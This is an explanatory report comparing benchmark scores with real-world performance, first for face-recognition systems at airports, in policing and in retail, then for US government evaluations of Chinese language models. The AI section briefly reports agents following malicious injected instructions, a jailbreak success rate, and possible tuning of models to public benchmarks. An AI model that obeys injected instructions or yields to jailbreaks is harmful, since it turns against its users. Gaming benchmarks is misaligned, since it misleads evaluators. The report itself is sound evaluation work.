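In late 2018 the United States began a pilot in which airline passengers look into a camera instead of showing a boarding pass. Software compares each face with photographs of the people booked on the flight. A match lets the passenger board and, for visa holders, records that they have left the country. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) simulated 567 departures with real border photographs to estimate how well this could work.

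For each flight, the researchers filled a gallery with arrival photographs of 420 people, about as many as a large jet carries. All 420 held passports from the same part of the world, because passengers on a flight to Japan look more alike than travelers picked at random. The researchers then searched each gallery with about 130,000 photographs from departure gates. Searches for people in the gallery gave the miss rate, and searches for everyone else gave the false positive identification rate (FPIR), which they held at one in 3,333.

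They ran 29 algorithms that developers had submitted between mid-2018 and April 2021, and the table shows eight. When the gallery held several photographs per person, it held an average of six for each.

| Algorithm | Submitted | Missed, 420 people, one photo each | Missed, 420 people, several photos each | Missed, 42,000 people, one photo each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLabs-10 (Russia) | February 2021 | 0.13% | 0.02% | 0.61% |
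| Idemia-8 (France) | March 2021 | 0.15% | 0.02% | 0.49% |
| CloudWalk (China) | February 2021 | 0.18% | 0.03% | 0.43% |
| SenseTime-5 (China) | December 2020 | 0.45% | 0.28% | 0.85% |
| Neurotechnology-8 (Lithuania) | March 2021 | 0.59% | 0.08% | 4.12% |
| Microsoft-6 (United States) | October 2018 | 0.71% | 0.23% | 3.21% |
| NEC-3 (Japan) | October 2018 | 1.29% | 0.99% | 1.78% |
| Idemia-4 (France) | June 2018 | 8.13% | 4.96% | 17.81% |

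The Russian algorithm recognized every passenger on 428 of the 567 flights when it had one photograph of each person, and on 545 when it had several. A 2007 US law calls for the government to verify 97 percent of travelers' departures, and nearly all the algorithms were accurate enough to meet that standard.

The progress NIST had seen on mugshots also appeared here. Idemia's March 2021 algorithm made about one-fiftieth as many errors as the one the company had submitted less than three years earlier. The choice of algorithm mattered more than either the number of photographs per person or a hundredfold increase in the size of the gallery.

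The companies' ranking in NIST's large mugshot searches did not carry over to the airport simulation. NEC-2 and NEC-3 had been the most accurate algorithms in the mugshot searches in 2018 and were still among the top five in 2021. In the airport simulation with several photographs per person, they came 24th and 25th of 29. Microsoft's algorithm from the same month missed less than a quarter as many travelers. Part of the reason may be that the simulation enrolled each photograph separately, while NIST's usual search test gives an algorithm all of a person's photographs at once so that it can combine them.

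NEC's algorithms rose to 11th and 12th when the gallery grew to 42,000, the number of people who might pass through an airport's security checkpoint in a day. They rose because a larger gallery requires a higher threshold, which hardly increases their miss rate. An airport choosing software for its checkpoint would therefore want a different ranking from an airline choosing software for a gate, even with the same cameras and travelers.

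### What happens at a real gate

Grother and colleagues state that their results do not show how well the government's boarding system works. The real system should do better than the simulation for several reasons. It can use passport and visa pictures, which are sharper than the arrival photographs NIST had. Cameras have probably improved since the departure pictures were taken in 2018 and early 2019. A real flight also carries a more mixed group of people than the simulated ones, so it should produce fewer false matches.

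Other differences work in the opposite direction. Airline staff sent some very tall or short passengers, and people with children, to the paper line, so the test may have too few of the hardest faces. The simulation also leaves out cases where the camera failed to take a picture. One of the researchers watched boarding at five airports in June 2019 and saw cameras that failed to fire, or fired only after the traveler had walked away and come back. Children stood on tiptoe to reach cameras mounted more than five feet up. At some gates the camera photographed nearby airline staff and matched them to passengers.

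Some travelers have no earlier photograph on file, for example because they are visiting for the first time, and no algorithm can match them. If the three steps are independent, the share of passengers who board by face is

share with a photograph on file × share the camera captures × share the algorithm matches

Suppose 98 percent of passengers have a photograph on file, the camera captures 97 percent of them, and the algorithm matches 99.87 percent of those, as the best one did in the simulation. Only 94.9 percent of passengers then board using facial recognition, which is short of the legal target. A perfect algorithm would raise that by about 0.1 percentage points, while a camera that captured everyone would raise it by almost three.

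NIST also didn't have the software running at the gates. It tested prototypes and cannot confirm that any of them has been deployed. In 2019 it planned to test the operational algorithm on images from the boarding system, which would have measured the link directly, but the plan fell through for several reasons, including the COVID pandemic.

### Cameras and algorithms together

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has measured how much the camera contributes. At its Biometric Technology Rallies, held at a test facility in Maryland, volunteers pass through an unstaffed station where a vendor's camera has a few seconds to photograph them. DHS then runs the pictures through other companies' matching algorithms, so it can score many combinations of camera and algorithm.

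In its 2021 Biometric Rally, DHS tested five cameras and ten algorithms on 601 volunteers. On average, the 50 camera-algorithm combinations identified 95 percent of people without masks and 86 percent of people with them. Three-quarters of the errors occurred when the system took the picture and the rest in matching, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* (2022). If that split holds for unmasked people, perfect matching would have raised their identification rate to only about 96 percent.

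Individual combinations varied widely around the average. The best one made no errors on women, while the worst identified only 81 percent of them. The lowest rate for men was 79 percent.

Capturing faces had been a problem from the start. In the 2018 rally, 333 people used 11 face cameras. One picture of each person from each camera would have made 3,663 pictures, but the cameras produced 3,324, about 9 percent fewer. Every camera failed on at least one person, according to *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020).

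Experts reviewed every product before the 2019 rally and judged it good enough to take part. Only 12 of the 97 combinations reached the goal of identifying 99 percent of volunteers, Defense Daily reported. Yevgeniy Sirotin, who works for a DHS contractor, warned that an agency that picked a camera and an algorithm without further testing might have about a 12 percent chance of success. The chance would be higher for a buyer of face recognition, because the 97 included fingerprint and iris systems, and all 12 successes were face systems.

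In 2019, four algorithms identified every volunteer using pictures from one camera. A fifth identified 96.5 percent using the same camera, so the gap came mainly from the algorithms. But no algorithm reached 100 percent with any other camera, so even the best four depended on a good picture.

Biometric Update's *DHS S&T Biometric Technology Rally results suggest face best for fast processing* identified the camera as Tascent's and one of the four algorithms as Rank One's. In NIST's simulated flights, with several photographs per person, Rank One's algorithms from 2020 placed 21st and 23rd of 29. The rally used a different version, but the company's perfect score with Tascent's camera suggests that a mid-ranked developer can do very well with good pictures.

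A perfect score on so few people is weak evidence about small differences in accuracy, though. The 2019 rally had 430 volunteers, and a system that misses one person in 200 would have about a 12 percent chance of identifying all of them. A rally is large enough to reveal a camera that fails on one person in ten, but separating an error rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.5 percent takes much larger collections, such as NIST's.

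Cameras also affect demographic differences. Sirotin (2021) analyzed 148 combinations from the 2019 and 2020 rallies. Two pictures of the same person tended to get a higher similarity score if the person's skin was lighter, and the size of this effect depended on the camera. Skin lightness predicted the score better than race did. MeriTalk's *DHS report facial rec results promising despite tech issues* says some systems had trouble setting the exposure for people with darker skin. In the 2021 rally, the combinations matched 93 percent of people with darker skin and 97 percent of those with lighter skin. NIST tests every algorithm on the same stored pictures, so a buyer could not use its table to find a gap that a particular camera produces.

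In January 2025, DHS reported that its fully operational face biometric systems, such as identity checks at airports, worked more than 99 percent of the time on average, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*. That is consistent with NIST's results from simulated flights, but an average over several systems can't confirm the estimate for any one algorithm. MeriTalk reported that in a prototype for TSA PreCheck, a faster security line for approved travelers, the step that finds a face before taking the picture succeeded only 88 to 97 percent of the time, and less often for people with darker skin. DHS responded by letting staff take the picture manually.

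### Selfies and identity cards

People who prove their identity from home use their own phones, in whatever light they have. Fatima and colleagues tested five commercial products. Four rejected between 10.5 and 15.8 percent of genuine users, and the fifth rejected more than half. Leading algorithms in NIST's test fail on a few tenths of a percent of photographs of most kinds, so even the best product's rejection rate was dozens of times higher.

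Three of the five products used face matching algorithms that NIST had tested, while the other two used algorithms it had not. The study doesn't name the vendors, so readers can't tell whether the three products with tested algorithms did better, or whether one of those three was the product that rejected more than half its users.

The study's rejection rates could be higher or lower than those real customers face. Participants did not learn whether a product had accepted them, so they could not try again with a better picture, as a bank's customer usually would. But the study also left out people who gave up partway, some for technical reasons, and a real applicant who gives up does not get the account or benefit.

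DHS tests the parts of such products separately, which makes it easier to see what went wrong. Its researchers first had to collect their own data. John Howard, who presented the results of the first matching test, said that in the summer of 2023 nobody had a curated set of identity documents and selfies from the same people, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*.

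In DHS's 2025 test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, 16 vendors entered systems that compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity card. The pictures came from 1,632 volunteers and three models of phone, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Five systems met all of DHS's goals. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reported that three wrongly rejected more than half of genuine pairs. Paravision says its system rejected fewer than 0.08 percent. Taking the selfie caused little trouble, but some systems failed to find and crop the face on the card. Sirotin thought configuration might explain some of the very high error rates, which would mean a good algorithm could have failed because it was set up badly.

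The test also confirmed NIST's finding that false matches rise more than tenfold when two people are demographically similar. The median system made 11 times as many when the impostor was similar to the cardholder. Only seven of the 16 systems kept such errors to an acceptable level.

A face matcher can't catch a criminal who puts his own photograph on a card in someone else's name, so an identity check also has to detect forged cards. DHS tested seven document checkers on real cards from Maryland and California and on forgeries made with the help of a federal investigations laboratory. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, one wrongly rejected only 0.6 percent of the real cards but accepted 13.8 percent of the forgeries. Another rejected more than 97 percent of the real cards and still accepted over 10 percent of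 the forgeries. A bank that bought the face matcher with the lowest error rate in NIST's test could still be easy to defraud if its document checker accepted forged cards.

In September 2026, DHS made the program's test attacks harder by adding deepfakes and AI-generated identity cards (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). Vendors apply separately for document checks, selfie matching and attack detection. A buyer can infer little from a good 2025 result about how well a product handles these attacks, because criminals can change their methods after a test, whereas the difficulty of an old mugshot stays the same.

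### Faces in video

Police and shops often need to recognize people who walk past a camera without looking at it. NIST has tested this with actors and with television footage. Hom and colleagues compare the lowest miss rates from the 2015 and 2024 tests.

| Setting | People in gallery | Best miss rate in 2015 | Best miss rate in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 45% | 0% |
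| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Airport concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Television news | 935 | 62% | 20% |

Software improved greatly in every setting, as it had on still photographs. But the best miss rate in 2024 still ranged from about zero to 20 percent depending on the footage. Television footage remained the hardest because it often shows celebrities from the side, and the gallery pictures were also unposed. The rows are not strictly comparable, since NIST allowed one false positive in total at the boarding gate and 200 in the arena. Some settings used only 50 actors, too few to show much about how the software performs on different groups of people. In the 2024 test, algorithms could recognize cooperative people at 300 meters, but accuracy fell sharply at 650 meters and beyond.

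### Live face recognition by British police

The Metropolitan Police in London and South Wales Police use NEC software to scan crowds for people on a watchlist. Officers near the camera receive an alert when a passer-by scores above the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the system by having volunteers walk past police cameras, and published the results in the *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023).

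At a threshold of 0.6 on NEC's scale, the software recognized 89 percent of the volunteers on the watchlist. It gave a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000 when the list had 10,000 people, and about one in 60,000 when it had 1,000. The formula N × FMR predicts this tenfold difference, with a false match rate (FMR) of about one in 60 million. NPL found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at this threshold. At lower thresholds, the software gave more false alerts, disproportionately for Black people.

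NEC's algorithm of October 2018 missed 1.3 percent of travelers in NIST's simulated flights, compared with 11 percent of the people on the watchlist in NPL's test. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the software, because NPL tested a commercial product and NIST tested prototypes. The conditions explain at least some of it, since passengers at a gate stop and face the camera, while pedestrians look at their phones or walk behind someone taller. NPL's threshold was also much stricter. Its FMR of one in 60 million would produce only about one false positive in 140,000 searches of a 420-person gallery.

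The error rates also do not determine what share of alerts are correct, because that depends on how many wanted people walk past. If the cameras scan 60,000 people against a list of 10,000, there will be about ten false alerts. If 20 people on the list are in the crowd, the software will find about 18 of them, and roughly two-thirds of the alerts will be correct. If only two are there, about five alerts in six will be wrong, even though the software is equally accurate.

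### The Police National Database

British police also search stored custody photographs for faces from crime scenes, using an algorithm from the German company Cognitec on the Police National Database. The Home Office published NPL's evaluation of it in December 2025. At a low threshold, these were the shares of searches for people who were not in the database that returned a false match:

| Person searched for | False positive identification rate |
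|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

About one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned someone else. The false positive rate for Black people as a whole was more than 100 times the rate for white people. NIST had reported in 2019 that false positive rates often differ this much between groups. Its demographic results were a useful warning, but an overall accuracy ranking would not have shown the problem.

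Cognitec's own NIST results contain no such warning. The company entered an algorithm in March 2021, and Grother and colleagues name it as one of three developers whose false positive rates differed notably less between women and men than others' did. But in the British database, the false positive rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men. The versions of the algorithm do not match, and NIST compared all women with all men, which could hide a large difference within one ethnic group, but a buyer who relied on the NIST results would still have been misled about the product it was getting.

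Police can reduce the bias by raising the threshold, but they then get fewer leads. The *Guardian* reported in December 2025 that police leaders had ordered a higher threshold after learning of the problem. The share of searches that returned a potential match then fell from 56 to 14 percent, and the leaders reversed the decision after forces complained. A laboratory that reports error rates at every threshold still can't predict which one the police will choose or whether they will keep it.

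An officer is supposed to check each candidate match before acting on it, but people make many mistakes when they compare unfamiliar faces. How often they catch the software's false positives depends on the algorithm and its threshold, according to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026). One plausible reason is that the only false matches to pass a strict threshold are between people who look very much alike, who are also the hardest for a reviewer to tell apart. If so, a better algorithm produces fewer false matches, but they are harder to catch, and a tester can't calculate the whole process's error rate by multiplying the software's rate by a fixed human one.

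### Rite Aid

The US drugstore chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years. The FTC said the system had "generated thousands of false-positive matches". Hom and colleagues cite this as an example of the effects of false positives when a system is in use.

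The FTC's complaint describes failures at almost every stage. Rite Aid filled its gallery with tens of thousands of pictures, many blurred or dark, from security cameras and employees' phones. It did not test the system's accuracy before using it or track how often alerts were wrong. In one five-day period, a single picture in the gallery triggered more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. Nobody could have been in so many places, so a basic check of the alerts would have revealed the mistake. Employees responding to alerts followed customers, searched them or called the police. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

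Poor pictures can produce false matches with many strangers, as Grother has shown with very low-resolution images, and Rite Aid had no effective rule to keep such pictures out of its gallery. NIST does test poor images, but its published error rates apply to its own photographs at a threshold it sets. Rite Aid could not have used those rates to predict how many false alerts to expect from its own pictures, whose quality nobody had measured. The company could have found out cheaply by running the system in a few stores for a week, without telling staff to act on the alerts, and counting the false ones.

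### How much a score predicts

NIST's scores are a reliable guide to broad progress. Error rates fell steeply for mugshots, airport photographs and video, and by 2021 nearly all the recent algorithms NIST tested could meet a border agency's legal target. Testers have also found large differences between algorithms wherever they have looked, including in whole systems with real cameras. A company near the bottom of NIST's table is therefore a bad choice for almost any job.

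A buyer can't expect a system with a miss rate of 0.1 percent in NIST's table to come close to that rate at a gate, on a street or on a customer's phone. The extra errors come from cameras, lighting, old photographs on file and settings, which differ from one site to the next, so a buyer can't calculate the real rate with a standard correction. A small lead in rank is even less reliable, since a change of photographs was enough to move NEC from the top five to the bottom six.

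The evidence linking a vendor's NIST rank to its results in whole systems is also biased, because DHS identifies companies only by aliases and vendors reveal their own mainly when they have done well. Paravision, a leading American company in NIST's test, announced that it was one of the vendors with a perfect score for all skin tones in the 2021 rally when paired with the best camera, and that it met every goal in the 2025 selfie test. If another NIST leader failed either test, it had no reason to say so. DHS could settle the question by publishing how well NIST ranks predict results in its own tests, without naming any company.

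Some widely used products have no NIST score because NIST does not test cloud services, as Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*. They also note that outsiders cannot check NIST's secret photographs for hidden flaws. They tested five cloud services on recent web pictures of celebrities and Olympic athletes and found lower accuracy for Asian women. One of the five was Face++, which belongs to Megvii, a Chinese company that was among the leaders of NIST's verification table in 2024. Megvii earned that place with a program it had sent to NIST, and Face++ customers may be using a different one.

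## The US government's evaluations of Chinese AI models

Face recognition companies decide which program NIST tests, so the tested version may differ from the one they sell. CAISI, the NIST unit that evaluates AI models, can usually avoid this problem with Chinese language models because their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model has learned in training. CAISI can download the same files as everyone else and doesn't need the developer to apply or consent.

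Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. President Trump's AI Action Plan then directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it published the assessments described here as CAISI.

### Six reports in twelve months

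The first report, in September 2025, covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and cybersecurity, it solved over 20 percent more tasks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

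CAISI also tested security, including how often agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, follow malicious instructions that divert them from the user's task. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model did so 12 times as often as those based on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

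In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a month earlier. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but still behind the leading American models. The table gives some of CAISI's scores, in percent.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
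| CVE-Bench | Cybersecurity | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

Kimi beat Opus 4 in mathematics and science. It was slightly ahead of GPT-5 on SMT 2025, but GPT-5 scored higher on CAISI's other mathematics test, OTIS-AIME 2025 (91.9 to 84.3 percent). Kimi trailed both American models in cybersecurity and software. On general knowledge, the four models' scores were so close that the test barely distinguished them. CAISI described Kimi as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. That fits most of the results, but Kimi scored 14 points higher on CVE-Bench.

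The third report, published on May 1, 2026, was the first to give the gap between the countries in months. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier.

In July, CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released on June 16. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It rated the model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber ability as equal to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The gap was about six months overall and four months in cybersecurity.

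Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) checked the cyber result with its own tests and also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so UK AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months.

Later that month the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, but only for cyber ability. Moonshot had not yet published the weights when the first results came out, and the way it hosted the model limited the testers to a few evaluations. The main one was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks that measures how far a model can get in exploiting known software flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best models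 achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

The institutes also ran Kimi K3 ten times on a simulated company network with 32 steps to complete. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi finished all 32 steps once, while the two most reliable American models had done so six and seven times out of ten. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how Kimi would do against a well-protected company.

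CAISI's cyber assessment of September 17 covered GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reports that CAISI found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Z.ai's own ExploitBench figures put GLM-5.3 well behind the leader, at 54.4 percent compared with 78.0 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to a news agency report by Baptista and Chen. In early December 2026, CAISI's GLM-5.3 assessment was still the latest of a Chinese model on NIST's list.

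### How nine benchmarks become one score

DeepSeek V4 Pro, or V4 for short, is the best case for seeing how CAISI arrives at a number of months. CAISI ran it on nine benchmarks in April 2026, using the settings that DeepSeek recommends and the maximum amount of reasoning. It then combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each exam question together. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. CAISI uses the simplest version, in which the probability that a model solves a task is

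p = 1/(1 + e^-(ability - difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves the task half the time. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, it succeeds 73 percent of the time, and if it is two units below, 12 percent.

The models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties aren't known beforehand, so CAISI estimated both from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older ones. A computer found the values that best fit the pattern of successes and failures. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty. The method can compare models that took different tests, as long as enough other models link those tests, so CAISI can put a model from 2024 and one from 2026 on the same scale.

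CAISI converts ability into points similar to chess ratings. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, where the odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds on that task are therefore 14 to 1, so it succeeds about 93 percent of the time.

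| V4 solves the task | GPT-5.5 solves it |
|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 61% of the time |
| 50% of the time | 93% of the time |
| 90% of the time | 99% of the time |

CAISI gives each score a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference is about 420 to 500 points, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 11 to 18.

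The benchmark scores show smaller differences. On the cybersecurity test, GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent of the tasks and V4 solved 32 percent, an odds ratio of only about five. The ratio is smaller partly because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose both models always solve a third of the tasks and never solve another third. On the remaining third, V4 succeeds 50 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 succeeds 93 percent. V4 then scores 50 percent overall and GPT-5.5 scores 64 percent, so the odds ratio drops from 14 on the remaining third to 1.8 on the whole test.

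That explanation doesn't work for every benchmark. On FrontierScience, a set of difficult science problems, GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent and V4 scored 74, an odds ratio of 1.3. For the true ratio to be 14, nearly all the problems would have to be either trivial or hopeless for both models. More likely, GPT-5.5's advantage varies by subject. The formula gives each model a single ability score, so the fourteenfold figure averages over subjects with very large gaps and subjects with small ones.

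### Equal weight for five domains

The average depends on how CAISI weights the benchmarks. It gives equal weight to five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. The nine benchmarks run on V4 include three in mathematics but only one each in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. If only those nine are counted, the cybersecurity benchmark gets 20 percent of the weight and each mathematics benchmark gets less than 7 percent.

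Weighting domains equally prevents one from dominating just because it has many benchmarks, but someone who wanted a research assistant for a physics laboratory would choose different weights. In this version of item response theory, two models that take the same tasks and earn the same weighted total get the same ability score, whichever tasks they solve. A model that is very good at mathematics and poor at cybersecurity can therefore tie with one that is fairly good at both.

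The choice of domain can change how far behind a Chinese system appears to be. CAISI fitted a separate statistical model to the cyber results alone, and GLM-5.2 was six months behind in one analysis and four months behind in the other.

### From points to months

To turn a score into a lag, CAISI looks for the time when American models reached the same score:

lag = release date of the Chinese model − date when the American frontier reached its score

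V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. CAISI also draws a straight trend line through each country's frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than any earlier model from that country. The two lines are again about eight months apart.

A rough calculation shows how much errors in V4's score would affect the estimated lag. If GPT-5 scored about 800, the American frontier rose by 460 points in about eight months, or 57 points a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin of error on V4's score equals about two weeks. A 100-point error, for example from a poor choice of benchmarks, would change the lag by less than two months.

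A lag in months is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how much better the leading model is, which depends on how fast the leading models are improving. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in cybersecurity, but in CAISI's July report it scored 21 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 57 percent for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected organizations.

China's estimated lag fell from eight months for V4 to six for GLM-5.2, but part of that drop may have come from a change of tests, so it doesn't prove that China was catching up. CAISI left abstract reasoning, one of V4's weakest domains, out of the GLM-5.2 comparison and added ExploitBench. The 15 benchmarks behind the July chart cover four domains.

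### Where the gap arises

The table shows the percentage scores behind the eight-month estimate. GPT-5.4 mini is a smaller, cheaper OpenAI model. Technical problems prevented CAISI from scoring it on ARC-AGI-2.

| Benchmark | Task | Access to questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity challenges | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
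| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | Private | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software problems | Public | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Public | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics contest | Public | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
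| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics contest | Public | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics contest | Public | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

V4 scored more than 30 points below GPT-5.5 on the first three tests and at most seven points below it on the other six. It beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests (FrontierScience and the three mathematics contests), although its total is 199 points lower.

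An equally weighted average of the domain gaps, in percentage points, shows how much the overall gap depends on the first three tests. These figures are only a rough guide because CAISI fits its statistical model instead of averaging percentages.

| Tests included | Average gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 |
|---|---|
| All nine | 20.0 points |
| Without PortBench | 17.3 points |
| Without PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | 13.4 points |
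| Without PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond | 4.8 points |

DeepSeek's own report reached a very different result because it used other benchmarks. On those, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI accepts that V4 did well on those tests, but the two organizations disagree about which tests measure overall ability well.

### Did the developer tune its model to public tests?

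One explanation for the pattern is that DeepSeek deliberately trained V4 to do well on well-known public tests, or that the questions happened to be in its training data. V4 did badly on PortBench, which DeepSeek could not have trained it on because CAISI built the test and has never published it. V4 also did badly on ARC-AGI-2, which has a "semi-private" set of puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen.

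The largest gap between American and Chinese models was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. Chinese models also do badly on ExploitBench, another public benchmark. These results suggest that publishing the questions is not enough to raise a Chinese model's score to the American level.

GPT-5.4 mini is also hard to fit into this explanation. It scored within seven points of V4 on each of the eight tests given to both models. Its drop from 73 percent on SWE-Bench Verified to 41 percent on PortBench is as steep as V4's drop from 74 to 44. Either OpenAI also tuned its small model to public tests, or PortBench is much harder than SWE-Bench Verified for models of this overall strength. The pattern is not unique to Chinese developers in either case.

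The comparison with Opus 4.6 gives more support to the tuning explanation. V4 was slightly better at short-answer mathematics and science but 16 points worse on PortBench and 17 points worse on ARC-AGI-2. These scores can't show whether DeepSeek tuned V4 to popular tests or concentrated on mathematics and made real progress.

Some of the gaps are small because the tests are nearly saturated, especially the mathematics contests. SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience had more room for higher scores, and Mythos Preview later scored 90 percent on the first and 83 percent on the second. V4's small deficits on these two tests, seven and five points respectively, are therefore more interesting, and tuning could explain them.

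CAISI could test for tuning fairly directly by writing new problems that match SWE-Bench Verified in style and difficulty, then giving them to models trained before the problems existed. If V4's score fell much more than GPT-5.5's, tuning would be the likely reason. PortBench can't settle this because it differs from SWE-Bench Verified in the kind of work and probably in difficulty, as well as in secrecy.

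American officials have made a related argument about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House claimed that models distilled without permission only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

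A private test by dualuse, which evaluates models on security flaws it has found itself, gave a different result. *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* (dualuse, 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM 5.1 beat Opus 4.6, the model it was allegedly distilled from. This was one small outfit's unpublished test of one skill, but it is a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models look good only on public benchmarks.

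### Long tasks and unfamiliar problems

Another explanation is that Chinese models really are weaker at work that takes many steps or differs from anything in their training. Kimi K3's results fit this explanation, since it got about halfway through the simulated network while the leading American models nearly finished. V4's results on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, where the model works as an agent, also fit.

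However, SWE-Bench Verified also tests agents, and V4 trailed by only seven points on it. On ARC-AGI-2, which consists of short puzzles, V4 trailed by 33. Weakness at agentic tasks therefore explains the results no better than tuning to public tests does. Weakness on unfamiliar problems would explain the gaps on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but the gap on the public cybersecurity challenges would need a separate explanation, perhaps that DeepSeek put little effort into that skill.

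Even within cybersecurity, the gap varies by test. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding and verifying software flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8 percent, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 was far behind on ExploitBench. These are the company's own figures, but it had no obvious reason to inflate one score while publishing a bad one on the other test.

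The Chinese models that CAISI has tested so far were close to the leading American models in science and school mathematics, but clearly behind in building exploits and in the kind of programming that PortBench measures.

### Effects of the evaluator's setup

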